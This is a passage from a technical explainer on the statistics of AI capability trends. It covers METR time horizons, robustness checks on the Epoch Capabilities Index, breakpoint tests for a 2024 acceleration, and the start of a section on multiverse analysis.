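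A METR employee replied that many other curves also produce an exponential trend, and showed this with a crude straight-line fit. Another reader had estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length and found a similar trend with wider margins of error. The METR employee said the trend is exponential because the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a log scale and models' scores on them rise at a steady rate.

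If a suite had one task at each of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, a model that solved one more task than its predecessor would have doubled its horizon. METR chooses the spacing of the tasks, but the method does not guarantee that models will solve another one every few months or find the longer ones harder. So the trend is a real finding about models, but using it as a measure of capability means assuming that each doubling in length is an equal step in difficulty.

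Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better than the line did. The curve rose in a nearly straight line over most of its range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. For several models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

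This unevenness had surprisingly little effect on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimate of each model's underlying ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons. METR's straight-line assumption had averaged over the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they think the chart may track general ability on the suite rather than time horizons in the strict sense.

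### What larger suites and other fits changed

Most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in its February progress report, so they would soon have been too easy to measure better models. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Even so, the newest models quickly reached the edge of the suite, where their results depended heavily on how METR analysed them. METR (2026) examined these choices in a research note that March, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example:

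| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Opus 4.6 falls from 11h 59m to 7h 11m; most other models move by 5–10% |
| Fit other reasonable curves | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for random errors in task lengths | Frontier models fall by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

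The difference in the first row comes mostly from five public machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them, while Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the gains were probably genuine. The difference between 11h 59m and 7h 11m is about three-quarters of a doubling, or a little over three months of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

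The logistic fit can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the original curve too shallow, which raised the predicted success rate on long tasks.

METR concluded that the mix of tasks was a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices, most of which left the estimates within their existing confidence intervals. But the changes generally lower the newest models' horizons more than the older ones', which reduces the measured slope. Evidence of a recent acceleration therefore needs particular caution, because it depends on the newest models, whose horizons are the most sensitive to the analysis. When METR corrected an error in its fitting method in March, recent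 horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier ones changed less.

### Why errors in human times affect the trend less

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalysed the data on how long tasks take humans. METR treats each task's length as exactly known. The reanalysis allowed for the uncertainty from failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that no human completed, and carried it through to the horizons and the trend.

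Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.

The two results are compatible because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line on a log scale without changing its slope. A correction that varies between models may also change the slope very little. If correcting for the failed attempts raised the newest model's horizon by 47% and the oldest's by 28%, it would add a fifth of a doubling to the growth between them. By comparison, going from GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes to one of 16 hours takes nearly eight doublings.

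An error has to grow with task length to change the slope much. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data could not test. If so, the longest tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's figures suggest. If their true lengths were twice as great and the short tasks were unchanged, the rise from 4 minutes to 16 hours would contain one more doubling, and the doubling time would be about 11% shorter. Correcting for the random errors that METR examined in March would instead lower the newest horizons and lengthen the doubling time, because the longest tasks in a noisy set are disproportionately ones whose lengths someone overestimated. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

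### The November 2026 update

No task in Time Horizon 1.1 was longer than 30 hours. According to Newsroom America, METR's 20 November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks. Faisal reports that the time horizon of frontier models doubles about every 3.6 months on the new suite, which is about tenfold growth per year. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would reach about 100 hours in two years, about twice as long as it would with a doubling time of 131 days.

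The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies within the earlier confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, so it is compatible with an unchanged rate as well as an acceleration. The tasks have also changed. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks were double the true values, a horizon of a work week would really be half a week, and the frontier would be one doubling further back.

Nguyen and Fithian had warned in October about extending the suite in this way. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with length across most existing tasks, but there is no reason to assume it will among longer ones. If 40-hour and 80-hour tasks turned out to be almost equally hard for models, as 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are, horizons would rise sharply once models could do either. They recommend publishing a plot of estimated difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, so readers can see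 where the scale is uneven.

Besides the time horizon, Kinniment and colleagues use a METR capability index (MCI), which they model separately. Their update also includes diagnostics for the horizons and a set of robustness checks. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker on tasks requiring judgement than on coding, so the 3.6-month figure should not be taken as the pace of progress on research work as a whole.

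## Dropping benchmarks from the Epoch index

The Epoch index depends on its mix of benchmarks, much as METR's time horizons depend on their mix of tasks, so different benchmarks might give a different pace of progress. The obvious way to check is to remove some benchmarks and refit the index.

### Random subsets of the pool

In the original study, Ho and colleagues randomly dropped some of their 38 benchmarks, refitted the index and measured the trend again, 100 times in all. The median slope was 0.54 capability units a year, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the full set. Over three years, the two ends of that range would give gains of about 1.3 and 1.9 units. That difference matters for forecasts, but even the smaller gain is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is about 1.05 units.

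The width of such a range depends on how many benchmarks each subset leaves out, which the paper does not specify. For a simple average of benchmarks, the spread across subsets that keep a fraction f of the pool is proportional to √((1 − f) / f), so subsets that keep 90% of the benchmarks vary a third as much as subsets that keep half. If Ho and colleagues kept about half each time, their range roughly matches the uncertainty from drawing these 38 benchmarks from a larger pool of similar ones. If they kept 90%, that uncertainty is about three times as large as their range.

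The range measures a different uncertainty from the main estimate's confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, which reflects how far the frontier models scatter around the trend line when the benchmarks stay the same. Neither range fully includes the other's source of error, so the pace is less certain than either range shows.

The results also changed little in two other checks. The index's units are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues anchored the scale to WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its benchmark slope to 1. Using other anchors changed the estimates only slightly, as expected, since changing the anchor mostly shifts or stretches the whole scale. They also varied the minimum number of benchmarks a model needed to be included. A lower minimum produced more outliers but similar capability estimates overall.

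The anchor could still affect the comparison between subsets. If a subset has few scores linking WinoGrande to the newer benchmarks, the size of the unit is uncertain, and some of the spread from 0.43 to 0.64 may come from differences in the unit rather than in the pace of progress. A slope ratio would not have this problem.

Subsets tend to agree because most benchmarks put models in a similar order. When Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI cautions that correlations are higher between benchmarks whose models span many years, since a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

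*The Price of Intelligence* shows the limits of such agreement. It removed benchmarks flagged for contamination (test material that may have leaked into models' training data). The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new versions. But the measured trend in quality-adjusted AI prices changed by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a headline estimate of a 0.73 fall. Removing the benchmarks had changed the distances between models, and capability trends depend on those distances too.

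### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

Random subsampling measures how much a trend varies, but it does not identify the benchmarks responsible. Leave-one-benchmark-out does this by measuring the influence of each one separately:

1. Fit the index to all the benchmarks, pick out the frontier models and fit a line to them. Call its slope s.
2. Remove one benchmark, b, along with any model that now has too few scores.
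3. Refit all the capabilities, difficulties and benchmark slopes, and convert the results to the original units.
4. Pick out the frontier again, since its members may have changed, and fit a new line with slope s₋b.
5. Record the influence of the benchmark, s − s₋b. A positive number means that including it made progress look faster.
6. Put the benchmark back and repeat with the next one.

For 38 benchmarks this takes 38 refits, and Ho and colleagues report that each fit usually takes several seconds at most.

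A simplified example shows what each method can detect. Suppose an index's slope is the average of the slopes on ten benchmarks, and each random subsample keeps five of them.

| Slopes of the ten benchmarks | All ten | Leaving out one | Random halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.5, one at 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 without the fast one, 0.61 without any other | 0.5 or 0.7 |
| Eight at 0.5, two at 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.61 without one of the fast ones, 0.72 without any other | 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 |
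| Eight at 0.7 (mathematics and code), two at 0.2 (other fields) | 0.60 | 0.59 without one of the eight, 0.64 without one of the two | 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 |

In the first pool, leaving out one benchmark at a time finds the unusual one immediately. Random halves show that the slope is unstable, but an analyst would have to look through the subsets to find out why.

The second pool has two unusual benchmarks, so removing only one understates their combined effect on the slope. Removing one lowers the slope by 0.09, while removing both would lower it by 0.20. Random subsampling captures the combined effect better because two-ninths of the random halves contain neither benchmark.

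Both methods fail on the third pool. If mathematics and code counted for half of the index and other fields for the other half, the slope would be 0.45. Every random half gives a slope of at least 0.5, because at least three of its five benchmarks test mathematics or code. Every subset shares the pool's bias, so the subsets can agree and still all be biased. Most of the 100 subsets in the Epoch study would have shared its pool's probable tilt towards mathematics and reasoning. An analyst would have to remove or reweight whole groups of benchmarks, or add benchmarks from other fields, to detect that tilt.

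### The slope ratio was not tested this way

Ho and colleagues varied the benchmarks only when they estimated the average slope. They also found that frontier progress sped up in 2024, but they did not report how the ratio between the slopes before and after the speed-up changed across subsets of benchmarks.

The average slope can stay the same while the slope ratio changes. If the frontier rises by 0.4 units one year and 0.7 the next, its average slope is 0.55 and its slope ratio is 1.75. If it rises by 0.55 in both years, the average is the same but the ratio is 1.

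The ratio is probably also more sensitive to individual benchmarks. An old benchmark that recent models have saturated mainly affects the slope before the breakpoint, while a new and very hard one mainly affects the slope after it, so removing either could change one slope and barely affect the other. Each slope also depends on fewer frontier models than the overall average does.

This would be easy to test, because the study's code is public and 38 refits should take only a few minutes. In replies to readers of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff said they also planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks.

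### How splitting a benchmark doubles its weight

Both methods remove whole benchmarks, but what counts as one benchmark is partly arbitrary. In the original least-squares fit, each model's score on a benchmark adds one term to the sum of squared errors, however many questions the benchmark has, so MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions add only one term per model.

If someone split MMLU into two random halves and entered them as separate benchmarks, each model would get nearly the same score on both. The sum would then contain two nearly identical terms instead of one, which, as Ho and colleagues point out, amounts to doubling the benchmark's weight.

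In the first pool in the table, splitting the fast benchmark would raise the average slope from 0.60 to 0.68. It would also weaken the leave-one-out check, because removing one half would lower the slope only to 0.60, whereas removing the whole benchmark would lower it to 0.50.

Some of the benchmarks in the study are closely related, though none are duplicates. OSWorld and OSUniverse both test whether agents can operate a computer through its graphical interface, while GSM8K, MATH, a mock AIME exam and FrontierMath all test mathematics. The mathematics tests differ greatly in difficulty, but each new test in a field still gives that field more weight, so the balance of the index depends partly on which benchmarks researchers have chosen to build.

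Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the index to answers on individual questions, as item response theory normally does. Splitting a benchmark would then have no effect, because each question would count once whichever benchmark it belonged to. They used benchmark averages because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. Question-level data would create a new weighting problem, since MMLU would supply about 80 times as many observations per model as GPQA Diamond.

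### Benchmarks whose scores companies publish

Companies may train their models to do well on the benchmarks they advertise, or publish only the scores that make their models look good. Either practice could inflate the index. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one of eight AI companies had published a score with benchmarks on which none had.

They used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, because the unpublished ones tend to be newer and harder. That left nine published benchmarks, and they chose the ten unpublished ones with scores for the most models. They fitted capabilities separately on each group. The two fits needed a common anchor to be comparable, so they included one benchmark, from either group, in both fits. They repeated this with different anchors and averaged the results.

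Models came out 0.12 units higher on the published group. At 0.55 units a year, that is about two and a half months of progress. (The paper calls it a sixth of a year, which is slightly too low.)

They ran a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the gap. For each anchor, they randomly split the other benchmarks into two equal groups 100 times and measured the gap between the groups each time. The p-values, which measure how often random groups produced a gap at least as large as the real one, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the gap was not statistically significant. The p-values aren't independent evidence, because the tests for every anchor use the same 19 or so benchmarks.

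This result makes very large inflation unlikely, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate amount. If the gaps between random groups roughly follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 means the real gap would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant.

The comparison also mixes the effects of publication and subject matter. The published group includes FrontierMath, the mock AIME exam and several coding benchmarks. The unpublished benchmarks from those years cover a wider range of unusual tasks, such as writing stories, playing games and recognising where a photograph was taken. A company that concentrated on mathematics and coding for commercial reasons would do better on the published group without tuning its models to any benchmark. Conversely, training on competition mathematics could raise scores on benchmarks the company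 never mentions, which would make the gap too small.

The study reports only the average gap in capability, which, even if reliable, is not enough to determine whether the trend is inflated. If every model scored 0.12 units too high, the slope would still be correct. But if the gap grew steadily from 0 to 0.24 units over two years, the average would also be 0.12, and progress on the published group would be faster by 0.12 units a year, more than a fifth of the measured pace.

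Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting in the current index by running some evaluations itself and collecting others from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. Epoch acknowledges that the index can still overestimate models whose developers have optimised for particular benchmarks.

### One capability or several

Dropping a benchmark has little effect if the others measure the same thing. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 2026 to test how far twelve benchmarks do so. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve (the same model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations). Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls the economic benchmarks, imitate paid or practical work. They include GDPval, which compares models on professional tasks, and a test of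 banking workflows. Zhu asked whether these four measure something beyond general ability.

The first test was a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Zhu counted a factor only if it was stronger than the corresponding factor in random data. The first factor had a strength of 9.53, well above its threshold of 1.79, but the second had a strength of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this test, the leaderboard measures one general ability, and the economic benchmarks do not form a factor of their own.

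The second test used leave-one-benchmark-out to predict scores rather than to refit a trend. Zhu hid all the scores on each economic benchmark in turn and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks, first using a single average and then using three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. The difference is small but statistically significant (95% interval about 2 to 5.5 percentage points). The three factors clearly improved the predictions for three of the four economic benchmarks individually.

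So one number captures most of the differences between models but misses some information that improves predictions. The three factors also gave better predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so this information is not specific to economic tasks. The result held for linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

Zhu compared models at a single point in time and did not measure how fast the frontier moved, but the results help explain why the subsets in the Epoch study agreed so well. If eleven benchmarks can predict most of the twelfth, removing that one loses little information about which models are strongest. Part of this agreement may come from release dates, since newer models tend to be better at everything. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the common variation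 fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error included no fall.

Replacing one number with several also introduces instability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* ran its model ten times, and four of the runs settled on a second solution. The forecast dates for AI overtaking various groups of people differed between the two solutions by a few months to years.

### What the Bayesian version changes

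Epoch AI moved its index to a Bayesian model in November 2026 to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). The original study had drawn its error bars by changing one model's estimated capability until the fit's total error rose by 5%. These error bars show how tightly the scores constrain the estimate, but they don't correspond to any particular probability.

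The new method draws thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and benchmark slopes that are plausible given the scores. Epoch AI reports the average of each model's values and a 90% credible interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Every draw includes all the models, so the probability that one model is better than another is the share of draws in which it has the higher value. An analyst could also calculate a slope ratio in every draw, which would give a range for the acceleration instead of a single number.

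The fit also estimates each benchmark's noise level, σ_b. Actual scores vary around the expected score μ with a standard deviation of 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)). With σ_b = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50% and about 2 points when it is 99%. Least squares gave a 5-point error the same weight in both cases. In the new fit, that error is 0.5 standard deviations at 50% and 2.5 at 99%, so scores near the ceiling can have much more influence.

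The new method models scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects that the results depend on this choice.

Under the formula, recording a model's perfect score on the benchmark in the previous example as 99.99% rather than 99.9% would multiply the odds that its expected score is 99% rather than 90% by about 140. A change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in one score could therefore raise the model's estimated capability. Perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, so the effect would be greatest at the recent end of a trend. Epoch AI's inclusion rule limits this effect somewhat by requiring every model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

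Each interval describes a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose values Epoch AI fixes in every draw. Those two models therefore have no uncertainty, and any uncertainty about the true distance between them appears in the other models' values instead. If that distance were uncertain by 10%, a model at 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5, would have about 2.4 points of extra uncertainty. The ratio of two slopes would again be unaffected.

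The intervals measure how precisely the scores in the pool determine a model's capability, but not how much the estimate would change with a different pool. Splitting a benchmark in two would make them narrower, because the fit would treat the halves as independent evidence. Random subsampling and leave-one-benchmark-out refits are therefore still necessary, though they are slower with the Bayesian version, because each refit requires thousands of draws.

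## The April 2024 break in the Epoch index

The pace of frontier progress on the Epoch index appears to have nearly doubled in spring 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines to the frontier models and found a breakpoint in April 2024. The annual rise in capability was 0.352 units before the breakpoint and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This narrowly missed the ratio of 2 that they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

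Epoch AI later repeated the analysis on its published index, using data from December 2021 to December 2025. It found a breakpoint on 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. This result only weakly confirms the first, because the two analyses share most of their recent models and benchmark scores.

### Finding a breakpoint

The second analysis covered 149 models, 17 of which set a new record when they came out. The method has four steps:

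1. Fit a single line to the record scores and add up the squared errors.
2. Pick a date τ and fit two lines that meet there, using score = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ). The slope is b before τ and b + c after it.
3. Repeat this for many dates and keep the one with the smallest squared error. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates, on the assumption that there was no break near either end of the data.
4. Compare the best pair of lines with the single line, after adding a penalty for the extra parameters.

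The penalty is necessary because two joined lines always fit at least as well as one. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = n ln(SSE / n) + k ln(n)

Here n is the number of points, SSE is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. The single line has two parameters and the joined lines have four, including the date of the break. On the 17 record scores, the joined lines reduce the squared error from 237 to 138 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts this difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means the scores are 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one.

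A Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of a break is less convincing if a break seemed unlikely beforehand. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests starting from odds such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line. The Bayes factor would turn those odds into about 1.4 to 1 in favour of a break.

Epoch AI also resampled the frontier data 2,000 times, and the joined lines had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. The 90% range for the slope ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, so some acceleration looks likely, but its size is very uncertain.

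### Searching for the best date

Trying thousands of dates makes a break look more certain than it is. Suppose progress were perfectly steady and models scattered randomly around the trend line. A standard test at one date, chosen in advance, would wrongly detect a break 5% of the time. But random scatter nearly always produces something like a bend somewhere, and a search across all the dates will find it.

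For the 17 record scores, a test that treated 8 April 2024 as chosen in advance would give a p-value of about 0.007. Allowing for the search over dates raises this to about 0.04, assuming that the models scatter independently around the trend. The BIC allows for the search only roughly, because it counts the date as one more parameter, however many dates the analyst tried.

The sup-F test makes the correction directly. At every candidate date, it calculates an F statistic, which measures how much a break there reduces the error relative to the remaining scatter. It compares the largest F with the largest values found in data with no break. The Bai–Perron method extends this to several breaks at unknown dates. *Early-Warning Signals of Political Risk in Stablecoin Markets* (2025) uses it to look for sudden shifts in financial data.

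*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing machine-learning experiments, applied the correction to AI progress. It tested for a break at every model release with at least three models on each side. The largest F was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and the corrected p-value was below 0.001. To estimate the growth rate after the break, it also chose the break date again in each simulated dataset. Holding the date fixed narrowed the range for the doubling time to 2.3–4.8 months, so part of the uncertainty about the new growth rate came from not knowing when it began.

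Even a corrected test can mislead if it compares the data with the wrong alternative. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a change in early 2024 in how closely models' scores on four benchmarks rise and fall together, with a p-value of 0.004. This is not clear support for a sudden break in April, because the test compared the real sequence of models with 10,000 random reorderings. Shuffling the models removes gradual trends as well as sudden changes, so a slow drift could give the same result, as the paper acknowledges.

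### False alarms in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. In a typical simulation, 600 models come out over ten years, and each has scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability rises at a steady rate until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then rises faster. The benchmarks get harder at a constant rate throughout.

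With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

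The method also reported accelerations that had not happened. In simulations with steady progress, it did so 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If an analyst checked 100 periods, 25 of which contained a real doubling, and the method caught all 25, it would also raise about 29 false alarms in the other 75. More than half of its alarms would then be false.

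Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. They suggest borrowing better methods from research on time series and on sequential testing, which analyzes data repeatedly as they come in.

Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, used such a method on climate data to find when faster warming first became detectable. He ran the same test on 432 overlapping periods, all starting in 1970 and each ending a month later than the last. Stopping at the first significant result would have given too early a date, because each extra test was another chance of a false alarm. He therefore set a stricter threshold, one that chance alone was unlikely to exceed in any of the tests. With one of his trend shapes, acceleration became detectable between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in three temperature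 datasets and was still undetectable in the other two. Rerunning a break test after each new AI model requires a similar correction.

### How much depends on the models before the break

The slope before April 2024 is less reliable than the slope after it. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse pre-2023 results, the overall slope fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. The ratio between the two slopes also fell, to about 1.7, with the break in mid-2024.

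In Epoch AI's longer series, the frontier rose unevenly before the break. It went from 104 in December 2021 to 119 in March 2022, and reached 126 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. It then hardly moved for almost a year, and Claude 3 Opus raised it by less than a point in February 2024. No later model has led the index for as long as GPT-4 did, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The pre-break rate of 8.3 points a year is therefore an average over a fast rise and a nearly flat year.

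The table uses the published scores to show how much the choice of starting point matters. The break stays at 8 April 2024, and only the first model changes.

| First frontier model | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

Meta's LLaMA-65B was not at the frontier, since GPT-3.5 had scored almost ten points higher a year earlier. It counts as a record holder only if the data start in 2023, which excludes the stronger models released before it. GPT-4 came out less than three weeks after LLaMA-65B and scored 17 points higher, so including LLaMA-65B makes progress before the break look fast. Without it, the period before the break consists mostly of GPT-4's year in the lead, and the ratio is four times as large. Epoch AI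 treats GPT-4 as the first genuine frontier model in its standard data.

Older models' scores could show which figure is right, but they are poorly measured. GPT-3.5's estimate of 119 has an interval from 104 to 122, and Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110. The pace after the break stays at about 16 points a year in all three rows, so a forecaster can rely on it much more than on the claim that progress doubled.

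Ho and colleagues chose September 2024 as the worst case for their forecast because it was just before reasoning models arrived. The forecast came out slightly too low, and it would have missed by more if it had included models from before 2023. The published index has data back to 2021, and a line fitted to that data up to September 2024 rises 8.3 points a year and gives about 140 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150.

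### Why the break comes before the first reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the fitted break. If their training method caused the acceleration, the fitted date is too early. Epoch AI says only that the acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Its 90% range for the break date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending 24 days before the release.

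The fitted break may fall as early as April 2024 partly because the two lines have to meet. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the frontier stood at 130 in June 2024, and o1-mini raised it to 136.6 in September 2024. Joined lines cannot reproduce a sudden jump. They can only approximate it by starting to climb more steeply some months beforehand, so a jump in September tends to pull the fitted break towards an earlier date.

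Fixing the break at 12 September raises the squared error from 138 to 159. But it removes the need to estimate a date, so the BIC improves slightly, from 47.0 to 46.5. The slope ratio is still about 1.85. The scores therefore can't rule out a break in September, even though the resampling range excludes it.

Some of the speed-up probably came earlier. The frontier rose by 3.5 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, after gaining less than half a point in the year before. Neither is a reasoning model, although commenters on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suspect that Anthropic was using more reinforcement learning by the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

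One of the 17 record scores also seems to have the wrong date. Epoch AI gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 in May 2024. In its later data, the May version scores 127.2 and a September version scores 132.7. Using the September score for May would make the frontier rise too soon. Removing that point changes the result only a little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet joins the frontier instead, the break moves from early April to mid-May, and the slope ratio rises to about 2.0.

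METR's time horizons give a less consistent date for the break. Using the same kind of fit, Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also fitted two joined lines to METR's frontier models, but put the break in February or March 2024. A commenter with long experience of such fits warned that the position of the break is often unstable, and proposed refitting the lines with some points left out. When the author did this thousands of times, dropping a random 20% of the models each time, the median date was late April 2024, and the middle 90% of dates ran from the start of 2023 to mid-May 2024.

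An October break is well outside the range of dates in one analysis but is the best date in the other. Resampling can hide this kind of disagreement because it varies the models in the fit but not the shape of the trend. METR's acceleration is also larger. Going from doubling every seven months to doubling every four is a 75% increase in growth rate, nearly twice the increase in Epoch AI's fit.

The time horizons support the claim that progress sped up sometime in 2024, but they are not fully independent evidence because many of the same frontier models determine both trends.

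### A break, a bend or a jump

Both analyses assumed that any acceleration happened on a single date, but progress could have sped up gradually. Vera-Valdés proves that, with enough data, a break test will reject a straight line and identify a break date even if the trend steepened smoothly. Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations might be more continuous than their method assumes, and Epoch AI did not compare its two lines with a smooth curve.

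The 17 record scores allow a rough comparison. The table also extends each fit to two later records, 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

| Fit to data up to December 2025 | Squared error | BIC | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 237 | 50.4 | 157 | 161 |
| Joined lines, best date (8 April 2024) | 138 | 47.0 | 163 | 169 |
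| Joined lines, date fixed at 12 September 2024 | 159 | 46.5 | 164 | 171 |
| One slope, with a jump on 12 September 2024 | 161 | 46.7 | 156 | 160 |
| Quadratic curve | 180 | 48.6 | 163 | 171 |
| Actual record | | | 162.5 | 174 |

The data available at the end of 2025 could not distinguish a lasting acceleration from a one-off gain. A constant 8.8 points a year with a single jump of 7 points fitted about as well as either pair of joined lines, after the BIC adjusted for the number of parameters. The two September fits have a small unfair advantage because their date was chosen knowing when reasoning models arrived. If the gain was a one-off jump, progress would have returned to its old pace from a higher level.

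The faster pace continued in 2026. By June the frontier score was about 6 points above the predictions of both the single line and the jump with no change of slope, but within half a point of the prediction from the lines joined at April 2024. The estimate of about 15 points a year therefore also matched models that were not used in the fit.

It is less clear whether the change was sudden, because the quadratic curve did almost as well in June. But a quadratic keeps getting steeper, while the frontier in Epoch AI's data rose by about 15 points a year both from September 2024 to August 2025 and from then to June 2026. On the quadratic curve, the pace would have increased from about 14 to 17 points a year. This favours a change in 2024 followed by steady progress, but only slightly, given errors of around 3 points on some of the scores.

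A jump and a steeper slope could also have occurred together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that this combination performed best across three of its four measures of capability, though several smooth curves performed nearly as well on individual measures.

The newest scores are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026, rises by 14 points a year and predicts a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 is at the top of that interval. Between June and November the frontier gained 11.5 points, a rate of about 27 a year, although Epoch AI's switch to its Bayesian method may account for a point or so.

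That could be the start of another acceleration, but the only evidence is two records, GPT-6 Astra's and Claude Fable 5.2's. Bogaart and colleagues describe the latest score as just one data point. A test for this acceleration now would have to place the break close to the end of the data, where one unusually strong model can determine the slope after the break.

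## Epoch's 2026 test of four metrics and eight curves

Each break analysis above used one index and one way of choosing models, so a reader cannot tell how many other reasonable analyses would agree with it. Psychologists have a method for checking this, in which the analyst runs every combination of defensible choices and reports all the results. *Multicurious* (Short and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, notes that researchers make many choices that they can defend but seldom derive from theory.

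### Running every defensible analysis

The general practice is called multiverse analysis. The statistician Andrew Gelman helped introduce the name in 2016, in a reanalysis of a study that linked women's fertility to their political attitudes. The reanalysis covered between 120 and 210 combinations of choices, according to *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, and later analyses have covered thousands or even billions.

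A specification curve is a particular way of doing this. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, set out three steps:

1. List the choices that the analysis requires and the reasonable options for each, then form every combination, leaving out any that are invalid or redundant.
2. Run them all and plot the estimates from smallest to largest, with a panel underneath that marks the options behind each one.
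3. Test all the results jointly against what chance would produce.

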